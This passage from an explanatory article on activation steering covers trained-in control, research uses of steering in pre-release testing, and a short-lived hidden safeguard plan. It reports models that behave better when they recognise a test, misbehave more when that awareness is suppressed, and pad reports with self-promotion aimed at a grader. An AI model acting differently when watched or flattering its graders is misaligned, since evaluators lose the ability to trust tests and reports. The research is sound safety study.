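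Mancelle-3B, which has this kind of control built in, scored 35.0% on MMLU, against 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating their training text nearly ten times, which they did partly because of the computation needed to label more. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the training itself. Built-in control also did better in a smaller experiment, with 400 million weights and a conventional model trained on the same data. The method requires training a new model, so it doesn't help an operator who already has one.

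### Steering as a research tool

Researchers also steer models to find out what a representation does. Side effects are less of a problem for them than for a chatbot's users, because researchers can steer weakly and compare the result with what an unrelated vector does.

Anthropic uses steering this way when it tests new models before release. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, so researchers can weaken its internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *tim hua's shortform* describes such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which used autoencoder features. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

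Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an experiment in which researchers built three vectors related to being tested or watched and subtracted them at every layer. The steering strength was 1% of the average activation norm in the middle layer, low enough that any loss of quality was negligible. They also tried five control vectors built from meaningless contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

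Across 200 simulated scenarios, one of the three vectors made Mythos 5 less often mention being tested and more often misbehave. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Some control vectors changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from steering in general rather than from that particular vector. Anthropic also warns that these vectors can carry other traits, and that one vector may make the model friendlier and more conversational. Such side effects can mislead researchers as well as trouble users.

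In another experiment, on a different version of the model, Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation that a grader would score its code. The model then spent less of its text flagging minor decisions, promoting its own good conduct and saying that it had followed instructions, while its solutions stayed largely the same. This linked the way the model presented its work to something it represents internally, which prompting alone couldn't have shown.

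Anthropic also briefly planned to use steering in a public product. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI models. The announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed steering vectors among the possible methods. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected strongly, Anthropic replaced the safeguards within 48 hours with a visible switch to another model.
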